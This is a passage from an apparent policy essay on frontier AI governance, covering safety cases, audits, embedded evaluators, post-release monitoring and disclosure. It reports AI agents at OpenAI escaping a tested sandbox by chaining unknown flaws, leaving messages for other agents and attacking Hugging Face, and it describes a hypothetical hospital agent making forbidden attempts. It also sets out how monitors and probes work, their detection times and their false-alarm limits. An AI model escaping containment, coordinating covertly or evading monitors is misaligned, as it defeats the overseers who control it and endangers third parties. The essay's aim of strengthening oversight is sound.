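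thezvi thinks the full list would be far better than current practice, but that it would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it. That is a sensible change, since the first part of Larkspur's argument depends on how often the agent tries. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

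The July attack exposes a weakness in any such argument. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, so a safety case written in June could have cited good evidence that the agents could not escape. They escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. A case that relies on several independent safeguards is more robust. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that when a model reached the internet from an isolated environment in September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

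OpenAI has since suggested when companies should have to make such arguments. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose that companies show their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to cross a set level of capability. OpenAI would base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. An auditor would need the weights, the code and the text used in order to check a figure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

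### Audits and embedded evaluators

A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in the conclusion, so a regulator may want an outsider to check it. Audits vary widely in depth, and a reader who sees only the word "audited" can't tell a week of interviews from a year of full access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) addresses this with four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

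By this standard, six days at OpenAI's offices, examining a period that OpenAI chose, can give only limited assurance, however good the investigators are. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants deeper inquiries after incidents of this kind, to establish whether particular reinforcement learning runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. To trace behaviour to a training run, investigators would need a good record of modifications and the checkpoints from before and after the run.

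An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company for a longer period. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein, a METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, which a written description of those systems would probably not have revealed because its writers would not have known about them.

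Evaluators embedded in a company still depend on its cooperation. OpenAI's own staff saw warning signs in May, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. An embedded evaluator might have connected the signs, but only with access to incident reports and training records. The evaluator should also have the right to report a serious problem to a regulator without asking the company first.

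Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who can approve a release or how the company protects its weights, but it is a poor way to catch problems that develop quickly. At OpenAI, only two months passed between the first message that one agent left for others and the attack on Hugging Face. The auditor should therefore start with the modification log and the incident list, choose the year's most worrying changes, and test the versions before and after them. Auditors will also need standards, and thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027.

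### Monitoring after release

Tests before release can't cover everything that users will do. A developer that runs its own model can watch for problems and intervene, and OpenAI has greatly expanded its monitoring since July. Its system uses probes of the model's internal activity, automated reviewers that read conversations and tool use, and agents that investigate suspicious cases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the cost of the computing that OpenAI monitors.

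OpenAI says that, in a simulation of the July incident, the new system could have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors after studying that incident. It has also replayed other cases in which an internal model misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and that it judged everything they missed to be low severity. The next incident may differ from all of these.

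False alarms are the main practical difficulty. Larkspur's agent makes ten forbidden attempts in a million tasks a month, and the monitor catches nine. If the monitor also flags one harmless task in 1,000, staff will receive about 1,000 false alarms a month, more than 100 for every real one. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if it triggers one of the most severe alerts and they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A hospital could not work with an agent that stopped about 33 times a day, so Larkspur would need a more precise monitor or a second system to filter the alerts.

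Monitoring depends on the modification record because a probe of internal activity is built for particular weights. After further training, the same readings may mean something else, so the developer has to test its probes again. Monitoring also depends on who runs the model. If Larkspur published its weights, each hospital would have to do its own monitoring.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful events after release, since even perfectly designed rules won't prevent all of them. Each report should include the exact model version and, where possible, its system prompt and tools. If five hospitals reported the same fault, Larkspur could check whether they all had the same update.

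### The case for disclosure

Disclosed specifications may seem to have done little in these cases. Their defenders can make three good arguments.

The first is that disclosure discourages false claims. Charnock and colleagues point out that it creates a record people can use to check a company's later statements and practices. They also cite research that found employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit. Companies may respond the same way, but probably only if someone checks the record and a false entry carries a penalty.

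Disclosure also lets outsiders find errors that the developer missed or kept quiet about. Researchers needed Meta's published weights for comparison to show that some commercial services were not running its Llama models faithfully. Public weights also allowed CAISI to test DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek's defenders can use them to check CAISI's claims. It is less certain whether users act on such findings. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but most of that growth came before CAISI's evaluation, so it doesn't show that people ignored the results.

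The strongest argument for disclosure is that it builds the evidence for later rules. Bommasani and colleagues note that the science of evaluating AI is still immature, so they recommend policies that generate evidence as well as policies that act on it. Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 on the same grounds in the Carnegie report.

Critics can reply that gathering evidence is a convenient reason to delay stronger rules, and that the agents at OpenAI acted before anyone had finished gathering it. This is a good objection to disclosure on its own, but a much weaker one to a law that requires tests and incident reports now and uses the results to improve the rules.

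How much lawmakers learn also depends on what they collect. They would learn very little about break-ins from the parameter counts of 50 developers. They would learn more from modification records if each included test results from before and after the change. Suppose a regulator had 200 such records, and 40 of the updates introduced a new reward signal. If behaviour got worse after 10 of those 40 (25%) but after only 8 of the other 160 (5%), the regulator would have to check whether the 40 were simply larger updates. If they were not, it would have good grounds to require extra tests whenever a developer adds a reward signal. Few companies make enough updates to find such a pattern in their own records.
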